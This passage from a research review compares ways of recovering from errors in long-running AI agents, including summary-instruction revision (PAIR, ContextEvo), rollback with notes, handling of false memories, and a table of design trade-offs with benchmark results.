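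Dropping the oldest messages worked about as well as summarising them on one set of 147 tasks, except when the context limit was very tight. On a separate set of 168 tasks, summarising did better, with 71.4% success compared with 63.7%. Recent messages may matter most when an agent can look up older facts again. Dropping older messages could do more harm if the original source is no longer available.

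The researchers used such comparisons to improve the instructions for writing summaries. They took 12 of the points, generated three summaries at each, and ranked them by how many blocked or repeated actions followed. They then gave a language model the best and worst summary from each point, had it propose five new sets of instructions, and kept the set that worked best on development tasks. The success rate on the test set rose from 71.4% to 77.1%, but agents that kept their full history still did better, at 85.7%.

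The same group's follow-up, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, continued runs to the end. For each of 197 summaries, the researchers compared nine continuations with the summary and nine without it. Most summaries made the run longer, but only 12 added more than five steps on average. Eleven of the 197 lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. With samples of nine, small differences could easily be due to chance, but drops that large rarely would be. Most summaries therefore do little harm, but a few can cause a run to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded.

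This finding suggests concentrating on the worst summaries, and the follow-up's method, PAIR, does this when it revises the instructions. On AppWorld, PAIR raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three of its runs from 68.5% to 79.8%. The share was 78.6% without summaries, so the revised instructions made up for the loss from summarizing. Results on a retail customer-service test also improved, but stayed well below those with full history. Summaries didn't always reduce token use. Compared with agents without summaries, agents with PAIR used about as many tokens on AppWorld, 15 to 19% fewer on office tasks, and about 12% more on the retail test.

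ContextEvo, the method in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), revises more of the system that decides what a model sees. It returns to one decision in a recorded run, edits the context and samples the model's next action several times. An edit that improves the decision is evidence for changing how the software selects or stores information. After two rounds of revision with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores on tasks not used for the revisions rose by 3.0 to 4.6 percentage points across three benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the first round raised scores on such tasks for one benchmark and lowered them for the other two. After the second round, scores on the full task sets, which include the tasks used for the revisions, were above the starting point on all three benchmarks.

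When a bad summary or missing fact causes trouble in a run, PAIR and ContextEvo use that run to make similar errors less likely in later ones. They don't repair the original run.

### Errors in long-term memory

RIR keeps its notes outside the checkpoints so that they survive a rollback, but false notes survive too. It replaces its explanation of the latest failure after each abandoned attempt, but it only adds to its notes about the environment. If an agent wrongly records that a room contains nothing useful, it could avoid that room in every later attempt. Yu and colleagues describe unsuccessful runs in which a wrong diagnosis sent the agent back to an approach that didn't work.

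Rollback is even less suited to memories that last for months, because returning to a checkpoint from before the false memory would also discard everything the agent had learned since. The agent can instead delete the false memory or mark it as invalid from a certain date. Deletion is simpler, but an agent that deletes the $8 billion figure may find the trade website again next month and save the same number. A dated note that the figure was wrong would warn it. Neither method corrects other memories based on the figure unless the agent has recorded which memories depend on it.

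*Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. The signing-key simulation showed that stored conclusions can remain in use after their basis is gone, but it doesn't establish whether, over months of ordinary use, it is better to delete such conclusions or to mark them invalid with a date.

Looking only for evidence that supports a conclusion can also miss some effects of a false memory. In their survey of tracing methods, Wang and colleagues point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. For example, an agent that wrongly remembers a market as large might search only for large competitors, even if its report never mentions the market's size. Finding such effects would require a record of which memories the agent read before each action.

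### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it records | What it can reverse | What it can't reverse | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of context, files and programs | Saved states of the run | Changes inside the sandbox since the checkpoint | Outside actions, and errors from before the checkpoint | Strong on speed, weak on whether rollback alone improves success |
| Rollback with notes | Saved states and lessons from failed attempts | The same changes, with less risk of repeating the mistake | Outside actions and false notes | Moderate: gains with three models on most benchmarks |
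| Compensating actions | Tool calls and their undo actions | Bookings, payments and other actions that have an undo | Actions with no undo, and errors nobody notices | Moderate on cost, limited on how many errors it reverses |
| Outbox | Outside actions waiting for approval | Outside actions not yet released | Actions already released | Weak: mostly descriptions of designs |
| Edit and resume | Saved states and suspected errors | Some faulty plans and instructions | Failures caused by missing tools | Limited: no comparison with plain reruns |
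| Choosing among finished runs | Several complete runs | Errors confined to the rejected runs | Errors in every run, and outside actions | Moderate: gains on three benchmarks, but small on two |
| Revised summary instructions | How runs continue with and without a summary | Nothing in the current run, but later summaries improve | Information already lost | Fairly strong: repeated runs on three benchmarks |
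| Dated invalidation of memories | When and why a memory stopped being valid | Direct use of a false memory | Conclusions with no recorded link to it | Weak: few tests of long-term repair |
| Dependency records | What each claim relies on | Claims based on a withdrawn source | Influence that nobody recorded | Strong for explicit rules, weak for language models |
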